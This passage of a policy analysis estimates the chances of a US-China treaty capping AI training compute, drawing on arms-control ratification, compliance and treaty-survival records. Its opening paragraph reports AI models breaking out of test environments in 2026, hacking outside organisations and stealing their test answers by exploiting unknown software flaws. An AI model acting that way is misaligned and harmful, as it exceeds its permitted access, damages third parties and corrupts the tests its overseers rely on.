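The summer of 2026 provided a partial test. In July, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. One OpenAI model exploited unknown software flaws to break into another company and find the answers to its test. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that by early August a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, and he had already revised his estimate of the chance that policymakers would adopt Plan A. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe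 had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next Trump-Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Incidents that killed no one were enough to put AI on the leaders' agenda within two months, but not enough to produce a limit.

A frightening demonstration of AI's power can also make an agreement harder. It shows leaders that AI is dangerous, which lowers the score for racing alone in the game above, but it may also convince them that whoever develops the most powerful AI first will win, which raises that score. An accident in which the developers lose control of an AI would probably help a treaty more than a successful AI-assisted attack by one state on another.

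### Diplomacy in December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). Their Washington summit in September produced the regular talks and the incident channel, but no agreement to limit anything. *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (Holland and Brunnstrom, 2026) describes more personal diplomacy than public breakthroughs, and *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirming "no specific new AI developments". According to Mills, Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced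 AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

The dialogue is weak evidence that a treaty is coming. Brookings recommends a dialogue in which the two sides compare how they assess and reduce particular risks, and stresses that this is "not a negotiation at all". The dialogue may eventually help, though, because officials who have learned to discuss AI incidents could negotiate faster if their leaders later wanted a cap.

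Other countries have moved further than the United States and China, the two that matter most. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

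On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, in a speech the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will pursue it through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi already endorses human control in principle, so both countries could plausibly sign such a declaration, though it would still leave them free to train any AI system they liked.

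### A starting value for the training cap

The best available starting point is Metaculus's June 2026 forecast of a 9% chance of an agreement before 2029. Spread evenly over the two and a half years that remained, that is about 3.7% a year, which implies about an 11% chance of an agreement between December 2026 and the end of 2029. The chance probably varies from year to year. Trump has shown little interest in new limits and leaves office in January 2029, so an agreement may be more likely in 2029 than in 2027 or 2028.

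The 11% covers any agreement to limit frontier AI development, including political commitments and agreements with much looser ceilings. Plan A might well count, though it has no fixed cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. If about a third of such agreements were binding and as strict as the training cap, s would be roughly 4%. The one third is a judgement, and any value of s from 1% to 10% is defensible.

Some developments would justify a higher figure even without an accident. An American law limiting training would be a strong signal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, and that a deal is more likely in that order. Joint American and Chinese tests of monitoring equipment would be another strong signal, because they would show whether each side can check the other without learning too much. Scientists from many countries did similar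 work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades.

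## Estimating ratification and entry into force from past treaties

The factor e is the chance that a training cap signed by both governments becomes legally binding by the end of 2029. States have signed many agreements limiting weapons, and the share that entered into force is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in comparable cases. The estimator starts from this share and adjusts it for whatever makes the new case different.

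### Fourteen security treaties

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of such agreements. The remaining dates and the conditions come from the treaties themselves. Delays run from the day a treaty opened for signature. SALT I refers to two agreements signed together.

| Treaty | What it limits | Signature | In force | Delay in months | Ratifications needed |
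|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Nuclear tests, except underground | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 2 | US, UK, Soviet Union |
| Non-Proliferation | Spread of nuclear weapons | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 | The same three and 40 others |
| Biological Weapons | Biological weapons | April 1972 | March 1975 | 36 | 22, including the same three |
| SALT I | Missile launchers and missile defences | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 4 | Both parties |
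| SALT II | Missile launchers and bombers | June 1979 | Never | – | Both parties |
| INF | Intermediate-range missiles | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | 6 | Both parties |
| START I | Long-range nuclear forces | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | 40 | Both parties, later five |
| START II | Long-range nuclear forces | Jan 1993 | Never | – | Both parties |
| Chemical Weapons | Chemical weapons | Jan 1993 | April 1997 | 52 | Any 65 |
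| Comprehensive Test Ban | All nuclear explosions | Sept 1996 | Not yet | – | 44 named states |
| Ottawa | Antipersonnel mines | Dec 1997 | March 1999 | 15 | Any 40 |
| New START | Long-range nuclear forces | April 2010 | Feb 2011 | 10 | Both parties |
| Arms Trade | Exports of conventional weapons | June 2013 | Dec 2014 | 19 | Any 50 |
| Nuclear Weapons Prohibition | All nuclear weapons | Sept 2017 | Jan 2021 | 40 | Any 50 |

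Eleven of the fourteen treaties (79%) entered into force, with a median delay of 19 months. Both figures change when we narrow the set.

| Set | Treaties | In force | Share | Median delay of those in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 11 | 79% | 19 months |
| Limits between Washington and Moscow | 6 | 4 | 67% | 8 months |
| Particular states must ratify | 10 | 7 | 70% | 10 months |
| Any states count towards the threshold | 4 | 4 | 100% | 29 months |

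The three treaties that failed to enter into force all required particular states to ratify. The four that required only a certain number of ratifications all entered into force, but the United States has joined only one of them, the Chemical Weapons Convention. It never signed the mine ban or the nuclear weapons ban, and in 2019 it told the United Nations that it did not intend to join the Arms Trade Treaty. A numerical threshold is easy to meet partly because the states that matter most don't have to ratify.

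The six treaties in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limits are the closest match for the training cap. In each, two rivals restricted something they valued, and either could stop the treaty by not ratifying it. The treaties either took effect fairly quickly or ran into serious trouble. The eight-month median understates the trouble because it leaves out the treaties that never took effect. Only three of the six were in force three years after signature.

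The result also depends on which list is used. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022), an earlier edition of the catalogue, includes three more limits between the two powers. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 took a year to enter into force. Two limits on the size of underground nuclear explosions, signed in 1974 and 1976, did not enter into force until 1990, because the Senate approved them only after negotiators had added new verification rules. Including these three raises the share that entered into force to seven out of nine, or 78%. But only four of the nine were in force within three years, so a forecast with a deadline should be much lower than one without.

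### What went wrong after signature

SALT II already faced opposition in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, six months after the treaty was signed. President Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration shortly afterwards.

START I was delayed because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing, leaving nuclear weapons covered by the treaty in four countries. All four became parties alongside the United States, and Russia refused to complete ratification until the other three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine held out for compensation and security assurances until November 1994.

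START II never entered into force, even though both legislatures approved it. The US Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, postponed its vote after American and British air strikes on Iraq in 1998, and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 further hurt the treaty's prospects. The Duma approved the treaty in April 2000, but under the Russian ratification law it could not take effect until the United States approved related agreements on missile defence. President Clinton never sent those agreements to the Senate because he expected it to reject them. In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, and Russia abandoned START II.

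In these cases the treaty's terms were only part of the problem. The longer ratification took, the more chances there were for a war, a change of government or an unrelated quarrel to interfere. A training cap would face similar risks, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a dispute about chip exports. A long expected delay is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance that the treaty ever takes effect.

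### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how a very popular treaty can remain out of force for thirty years. It takes effect only 180 days after all of 44 specified states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, describes these states as the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. This condition keeps the treaty from taking effect without the states most able to build a bomb, but it also allows any one of the 44 to block it.

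The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996. President Clinton sent it to the Senate the next year, and in October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes for and 51 against, short of the 67 needed. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, and no president since has asked for another vote. The first Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification, although it continued to support the monitoring network.

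Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but revoked its ratification in November 2023, though it remains a signatory. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, reports that 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by July 2026. The treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 required states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it.

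The total number of ratifications is therefore a poor guide to progress. It rose by one between May 2025 and July 2026, but the number of required states that had ratified was still lower than before Russia's reversal. Member states have met every two years since 1999 to look for ways to bring the treaty into force. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reports that delegates at the fourteenth of these conferences welcomed new ratifications but worried that recent events had made entry into force less likely.

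The treaty may still have discouraged testing, but it counts as a failure when estimating e. A global AI treaty could fail in the same way if it required many states to ratify before it took effect. If 44 states each had a 95% chance of ratifying (an invented figure) and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%. With ten states it would be 60%, and with two it would be 90%. Real decisions are connected, but that does not help if several states are waiting for the same holdout.

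China, which is on the list, signed the test ban in 1996 but has not ratified it, so one-party rule does not guarantee that a state will ratify what its leaders sign. China could likewise sign a training cap and wait for the US Senate to act before deciding whether to ratify.

### The Senate

The US Senate votes on a treaty through what the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) calls a resolution of ratification, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, 34 can block the treaty.

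By 1999 the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. That is an approval rate of nearly 99%, but it excludes treaties that never got a vote. If the Foreign Relations Committee objects to a treaty or expects it to lose, it usually holds the treaty without sending it to the full Senate, sometimes for decades.

Counting every treaty a president submits gives a more useful rate. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway and co-authors did this for recent presidents in an essay for the website Just Security, written near the end of Donald Trump's second year in office. Of the 38 treaties Barack Obama submitted, the Senate approved 15 (39%) while he was president and another six after he left, bringing the total to 55%. George W. Bush submitted well over a hundred and won approval for most of them, while Trump had submitted one by the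 time of the essay.

Some of the decline comes from how the Senate now handles treaties. Floor time is scarce, so most recent treaties have gone through by unanimous consent, which lets a single senator block them. A training cap would be too important and controversial for unanimous consent, so its supporters would probably have to get through a full debate and win 67 votes.

The United States signed twelve of the fourteen treaties in the first table. The Senate approved nine of those twelve, or 75%. It rejected the test ban, Carter withdrew SALT II, and the Arms Trade Treaty never got a vote. The 75% may be a better guide than Obama's 39%, since many of the treaties presidents submit are on minor subjects that aren't urgent. But the most recent of the nine approvals was in 2010, and the Senate was less divided when it voted on the older treaties.

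The Senate can also attach conditions to its approval, which takes only a simple majority. If a condition changes the treaty's obligations, the other government has to accept it. For the training cap, a condition exempting military clusters could win over some senators but lead the Chinese government to reject it.

### Ways around the two-thirds vote

The training cap would probably have a higher e as an executive agreement, which doesn't need a two-thirds Senate vote. According to Just Security's *Executive Agreements*, the United States makes dozens of binding agreements a year, often more than a hundred, most of them as executive agreements.

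A few arms control agreements have taken effect without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. The part of SALT I that froze the number of missile launchers took effect after a joint resolution of Congress, which needs only a simple majority in each house. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was an executive agreement that Congress did not vote on. But the hotline did not limit any weapons, and Hathaway and co-authors found that agreements Congress approves after negotiation are even rarer than treaties.

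The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also narrows the president's options. It bars the government from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments except by treaty or with further authority from Congress. When the Senate approved START I, it said it expected any militarily significant limits to be submitted as treaties. A cap on commercial AI training might not count as a limit on armaments, but the cap in the running example would also cover military and intelligence clusters, so a president who bypassed Congress would risk a dispute with it.

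Courts probably would not decide whether an AI agreement has to be a treaty approved by the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have so far dismissed constitutional challenges to executive agreements without deciding which subjects require a treaty. Congress could still insist on reviewing the agreement, as it did in 2015 when it passed a law requiring the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review, binding or not.

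Congress would probably have to pass a law in any case, because an AI agreement has to control private companies. After the Senate approved the chemical weapons convention in April 1997, Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law that set out how international inspectors could enter American sites and when they needed a search warrant. The convention was in force throughout that period. If Congress must pass a similar law before anyone can inspect a data centre, it could approve the agreement in the same bill. This is the most plausible way around the two-thirds vote, though it requires a majority in both chambers and often sixty senators to end debate.

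### Few cases, and selected ones

Six treaties are too few to support a precise rate. If a coin lands heads four times in six throws, nobody concludes that it lands heads exactly two thirds of the time. A simple correction, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every possible rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After k successes in n cases, the best estimate is then

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

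For the six limits between Washington and Moscow, this correction gives (4 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 5/8, or 63% instead of 67%. For the four treaties with a purely numerical threshold, it gives 5/6, or 83% instead of an implausible 100%. The correction matters most when there are few cases and all had the same outcome.

Under the same assumption, four successes in six imply a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 34% and 87%. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. Washington and Moscow signed INF, START I and START II within about five years, while relations were unusually good, so these three treaties provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would. The sample is also limited because none of the six treaties involved China.

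A larger sample would not remove the other problem, which is that governments rarely sign agreements they expect to be rejected at home. Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a START III treaty in 1997, but the talks never produced a text to sign, so it does not appear among the failures. The verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention is also missing, because the United States rejected it during negotiations.

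To see how much this can matter, imagine that governments consider twenty treaties. Ten have a 90% chance of entering into force if signed, and ten have a 20% chance. The governments sign eight of the stronger ones and one of the weaker ones. On average, 82% of the signed treaties would enter into force, but only 33% of the eleven unsigned ones would have done so. (All of these numbers are invented.)

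Selection does not bias e as long as the estimator uses it only for treaties that governments have chosen to sign. The low value of s already accounts for proposals that are never signed, and the 79% does not apply to a proposal that no government has accepted. If a campaign pushes a reluctant president into signing, the treaty it adds is more likely to be one of the weak ones, so its e should be below the historical average.

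### The first AI treaty

One binding AI treaty is already waiting for ratifications. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026.

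Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member, so three members still have to ratify. If four more signatories, including three members, ratified by the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force by 1 April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature.

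That would be slower than the median for the security treaties, although the convention requires much less. It does not limit training or model capabilities, and the EU says it will meet its obligations regarding private companies through its existing AI Act. The slow start is mild evidence that governments do not hurry to ratify a treaty just because AI is advancing quickly. But an undemanding treaty may also be slow because little depends on it, so this is weaker evidence about how quickly governments would ratify a cap signed in an emergency.

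### Delay and the speed of AI

A delay of a year or two does little harm to a treaty on landmines, but it could make a training cap obsolete. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold saving in computation each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP loosens considerably while legislatures debate it:

| Delay | Computation needed at signature for what the cap allows at entry into force |
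|---|---|
| 8 months, the median for limits between Washington and Moscow | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 19 months, the median for all eleven treaties in force | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 52 months, as for the chemical weapons convention | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |

Negotiators could write a ceiling that falls automatically from the date of signature, or let a technical body lower it. Neither would undo advances made before the treaty took effect. If China is six months behind, it would reach the level the United States had at signing before even a typical eight-month ratification was over. Companies in both countries would also have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the ban took effect. A signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, but governments could argue for months about whether training one more large model would defeat it.

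The usual legal remedy for delays in entry into force is provisional application, in which states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. A state can normally stop by announcing that it does not intend to join. The Arms Trade Treaty let states apply its main rules on exports as soon as they signed.

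Acting before entry into force would work better for some provisions of a training cap than for others. Washington and Beijing could start registering chips and training inspectors on signing day, which would save the 120 days that the draft allows for registration after entry into force. The test ban organisation has already made extensive preparations of this kind. It has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year, and runs over 90% of its planned 337 monitoring facilities. But it cannot inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. The limits on executive agreements would also constrain an American president who wanted to let Chinese inspectors into data centres or halt military training runs before Congress had voted.

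Each government could instead stop its own largest training runs under domestic law while ratification goes on. That would avoid most of the delay if both did it, but the necessary law must already exist, and either government could reverse its decision. Neither this nor provisional application counts towards e, which covers only binding entry into force. An estimator who expects one of them should add a separate branch with its own level of risk.

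### A starting value for e

Without a deadline, the corrected rate for the six closest cases is 63%. But the training cap has to be in force by 31 December 2029, and nobody has signed it yet. If the signing is equally likely at any time between now and then, a treaty that takes four months to enter into force after signing, as SALT I did, would meet the deadline 88% of the time. The figure is 84% with INF's six months, 73% with New START's ten months and 67% with the Moscow Treaty's twelve months. It is 0% for START I and the two limits on underground explosions, which took too long to enter into force, and for the two treaties that never did. The average over all nine is 35%.

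If the treaty could only be signed in 2029, after Trump leaves office, the same calculation gives 15%. A severe AI accident would raise the probability. The Limited Test Ban took effect two months after signature and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments frightened enough to sign a training cap might move almost as fast. Approval by simple majorities in Congress would also raise the probability.

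A reasonable starting value for e is therefore 0.35, with anything from 0.15 to 0.7 defensible. Combined with the earlier value of 4% for s, it gives

A = s × e = 0.04 × 0.35 = 1.4%

About half of the loss from 100% to 35% comes from the deadline, which was an arbitrary choice. A later deadline would raise both s and e but also leave more years in which nothing restrains training.

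## Estimating whether parties will comply

Once the training cap is in force, it can fail in two ways. One government may train a forbidden model in secret, or one may openly leave and go back to training. The evidence on the two is so different that open departure deserves a factor of its own:

K = L × [1 − v(1 − d·r)]

L is the chance that the cap lasts from 2030 through 2039. The expression in brackets is the earlier formula for K, except that v is now the chance of a serious attempt to cheat on a cap that nobody has abandoned. If one side discovers cheating and withdraws in response, that failure belongs in r, and including it in L as well would count it twice.

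### The record of treaties in general

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, and colleagues published the widest survey so far of whether treaties work. Hoffman describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security mostly had no measurable benefit, and a few may have done harm.

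The team also compared four features of treaty design: procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results outside trade and finance. This fits Iklé's view that detection achieves little unless a penalty follows.

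Very little of this evidence concerns arms control. The survey covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes every bilateral limit between Washington and Moscow and would also exclude the training cap. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties show no effect because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. And a treaty's effect differs from compliance with it, as the UN climate convention showed. The survey is therefore a poor source for v, and is more useful as a warning against assuming that a treaty changes behaviour because its members obey it.

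### Easy promises and willing members

By the early 1990s several legal and political scholars had concluded that states generally keep their treaties with little need for punishment. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administrations or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly choose to make treaties that are easy to keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler music.

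They measure difficulty by depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they did not cooperate. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation, so even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

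The early nuclear treaties look shallow by this measure. SALT I froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The INF treaty and START I were deeper, but Downs and colleagues doubt that they prove much, because the Soviet system that had driven the arms race was collapsing. The Washington Naval Treaty was the most ambitious arms treaty before the Second World War, and it also had the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit for converted ships by nearly a tenth, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

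Companies in both countries already train models well above 10²⁴ FLOP and plan larger ones, so the training cap would require them to change their behavior drastically. The good compliance record of undemanding treaties therefore does not apply to it.

A second problem is that states that join a treaty differ from those that do not. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) studied Article VIII, a rule of the International Monetary Fund whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. From 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. Much of this difference appeared before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in about the four years before signing.

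An earlier study had controlled for measurable differences between countries, such as growth and reserves, and still found that signing made restrictions up to 27% less likely. Von Stein also corrected for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. She concluded that these hidden differences accounted for between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect. Signing still helped in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, but made almost no difference from the second year on. Her correction rests on strong statistical assumptions. PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects* summarises a reply that instead compared similar countries and found that treaties both select willing members and constrain them.

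This selection does not bias v, for the same reason that it does not bias e, but it does reduce how much of the drop in risk should be credited to the treaty. In some of the futures where the American and Chinese governments sign the cap, both would be frightened enough to restrain their companies without it, so the baseline risk in those futures is lower than in an open race. If governments comply because of the attitudes that made them sign, they may also stop when those attitudes change. The United States will hold two presidential elections between 2030 and 2039, and either could bring such a change.

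### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best evidence that an arms treaty restrains its members comes from Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), who studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been similarly likely to ratify. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those chances stayed constant, 50% of non-members and 11% of members would pursue nuclear weapons within ten years.

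*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most credible statistical answer available but explains why it may still be wrong. Some countries joined the treaty because they had no interest in the bomb, while others joined reluctantly and were then hindered by inspections and the threat of sanctions. The reluctant countries have an incentive to pose as uninterested ones, so no data set can fully separate the two groups. Hidden differences between countries would have to be large to reverse the result, but other research is less consistent. Of 13 quantitative studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

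A rate of 1.14% a year is also a possible base rate for cheating. If two members each had that yearly chance of trying to cheat and decided independently, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one tried within a decade. The rate is probably too low for the training cap, because the United States and China both have the means to break the cap and a rival to worry about. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have neither the means to build a bomb nor a rival who might build one first.

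### When great powers cheated

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and almost immediately began the largest known violation of an arms treaty. The convention banned biological weapons outright but did not provide for inspections. In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which made civilian medicines as a cover for weapons work, and the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a violation, but it learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

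Soviet leaders risked little by cheating because there were no inspectors, and they believed they were only keeping up with the Americans. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had been convinced the United States also had a secret programme, though President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. A government can therefore cheat because it wrongly believes its rival is cheating, so inspections that reassure an honest party lower v even if they never catch anyone.

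The case was extreme but not unique. Eight of the treaties in the earlier table took effect and bound both Washington and Moscow. Moscow seriously violated four of them:

- the biological weapons convention
- the part of SALT I on missile defences, with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the Soviet government admitted in 1989 was a breach
- the INF treaty, with a forbidden cruise missile
- the chemical weapons convention, with undeclared nerve agents, one of which Russian agents used in England in 2018

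The first two violations began within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, and the fourth may have too. Laplace's rule gives a rate of 30% for two cases in eight and 40% for three in eight. These rates are based only on known violations, so they may be too low.

China has little record of limiting weapons by treaty with the United States, and the closest recent test of a promise between the two countries is a trade deal. Under the Phase One deal of Trump's first term, China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021. CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* reports that it bought 58% of the total it had committed to. This is better evidence about openly falling short than about secret cheating. The pandemic struck just as the deal began, and meeting a purchase target depends on buyers as well as on the government. The shortfall gives American officials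 a reason to distrust a Chinese promise, but it should barely change an estimate of v.

### A government's decision to cheat

Base rates can be checked against what a government would gain and lose. Let G be its gain if the cheating succeeds, C its loss if the other side discovers and stops it, and q the chance that this happens, which is d·r. Cheating pays on average if (1 − q)G is greater than qC, or

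q < G / (G + C)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a government is deterred only if it expects to fail at least half the time. If the loss is three times the gain, a 25% chance of failure is enough. The 32% threshold in Gan's model corresponds to a loss of about twice the gain.

Nobody outside a government knows its G and C, so the practical method is to assign probabilities to several kinds of government. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the more tempted of the two governments has a threshold of 60%, a 30% chance that its threshold is 40%, and a 50% chance that it is 10% (all invented numbers). If that government puts q at 42%, only the first kind cheats and v is 0.2. If it puts q at 35%, the second kind cheats too and v rises to 0.5. A modest change in how good the inspectors appear can therefore affect v more than refining the base rate would. The government acts on its own estimate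 of q, so leaders who overrate their ability to hide a project will cheat more than the true value of d·r would justify.

The gain from breaking away would probably grow over the ten years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses AI software from about 2030 while the world's computing capacity grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A party that broke away late in the deal could advance much faster because it would have far more chips. The training cap has the same weakness, because it requires both countries to register their chips but does not limit how many they own.

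Plan A tries to deter violations by placing each country's new data centres next door to its rival. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, the United States would build in Mongolia and China would build in Canada. Neither could defend its data centres there against the other, and each would destroy its own chips before letting the other seize them. A party that broke the deal would therefore lose most of the computing power that made breaking it attractive. It is unclear whether either government would agree to put its most valuable industrial asset in such a vulnerable place.

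### Whether fear of AI prevents cheating

Some supporters of a deal expect that governments frightened enough to sign one would have little wish to cheat, since a covert project endangers the government that runs it. The same Plan A co-author thinks the chance that either side attempts a significant covert project may be low.

Critics answer that fear affects where governments set the limit but doesn't remove the temptation to exceed it. Suppose two rival governments agree on a ceiling at the point where a slightly more capable AI would add as much danger as benefit for them combined. A country that goes slightly past the ceiling alone shares the extra danger with its rival but keeps all of the military and economic advantage. More frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling but have the same incentive to exceed it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political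 Feasibility* that two states can both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should keep the lead. Either government could also come to resent the terms over time.

The critics' argument is strongest for small violations. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has little reason to build it in secret, whatever its rival does. But the training cap is below the level of models that companies have already built and sold. A secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be a serious violation, yet it would reproduce a kind of system that has been in use for years, and even a frightened government could consider it safe. Fear of AI should therefore lower v less for this cap than for one set just below the dangerous level, although the violations that fear doesn't prevent are also less dangerous. Governments sometimes keep inconvenient promises to protect their reputation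 or because they feel obliged to, and a calculation of gains and losses leaves that out.

### How long agreements last

With a constant 5% yearly chance of collapse, L for a ten-year period is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. At 10% it is only 35%.

The limits on nuclear forces between Washington and Moscow allow a rough estimate of the yearly figure.

| Limit | In force | Stopped working | Years | What happened |
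|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, missile launchers | Oct 1972 | Oct 1977 | 5 | Its term ended |
| SALT I, missile defences | Oct 1972 | June 2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| INF | June 1988 | Aug 2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew after Russia's violation |
| START I | Dec 1994 | Dec 2009 | 15 | Its term ended |
| Moscow Treaty | June 2003 | Feb 2011 | 8 | New START replaced it |
| New START | Feb 2011 | Feb 2023 | 12 | Russia suspended it |

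That is three breakdowns in about 101 treaty-years, or 3% a year. With so few events, the estimate is very uncertain. If breakdowns happen at random, a yearly rate from 0.8% to 7.7% would be consistent with the record, which puts the chance that a treaty survives ten years between 46% and 92%. None of the three breakdowns came in a treaty's first ten years.

New START shows that a treaty can remain in force long after its inspections end. It had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the two presidents agreed to in 2021. By then inspections had stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it said it would keep to the limits on numbers. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, so the limits had existed for almost six years without inspectors on the ground. Satellites can still count missile silos,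 but a training cap that lost its inspectors would lose much more of its ability to detect violations. An estimator should therefore treat the end of inspections as the end of the cap.

Two nuclear deals with smaller states broke down sooner. After a change of president, the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, a little over two years after it took effect. The 1994 framework with North Korea lasted about eight years. Adding both gives five breakdowns in 111 years, or 4.5% a year. But the INF treaty and the North Korean framework ended amid accusations of cheating, and v and r already cover that kind of failure. Without those two breakdowns, the rate is 2.7% a year.

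The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much better. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts one withdrawal in fifty years, by North Korea. But most of the treaty's members had no nuclear weapons to give up and were not about to build any, so its record is a poor guide to how parties would treat a cap on an industry they both consider vital.

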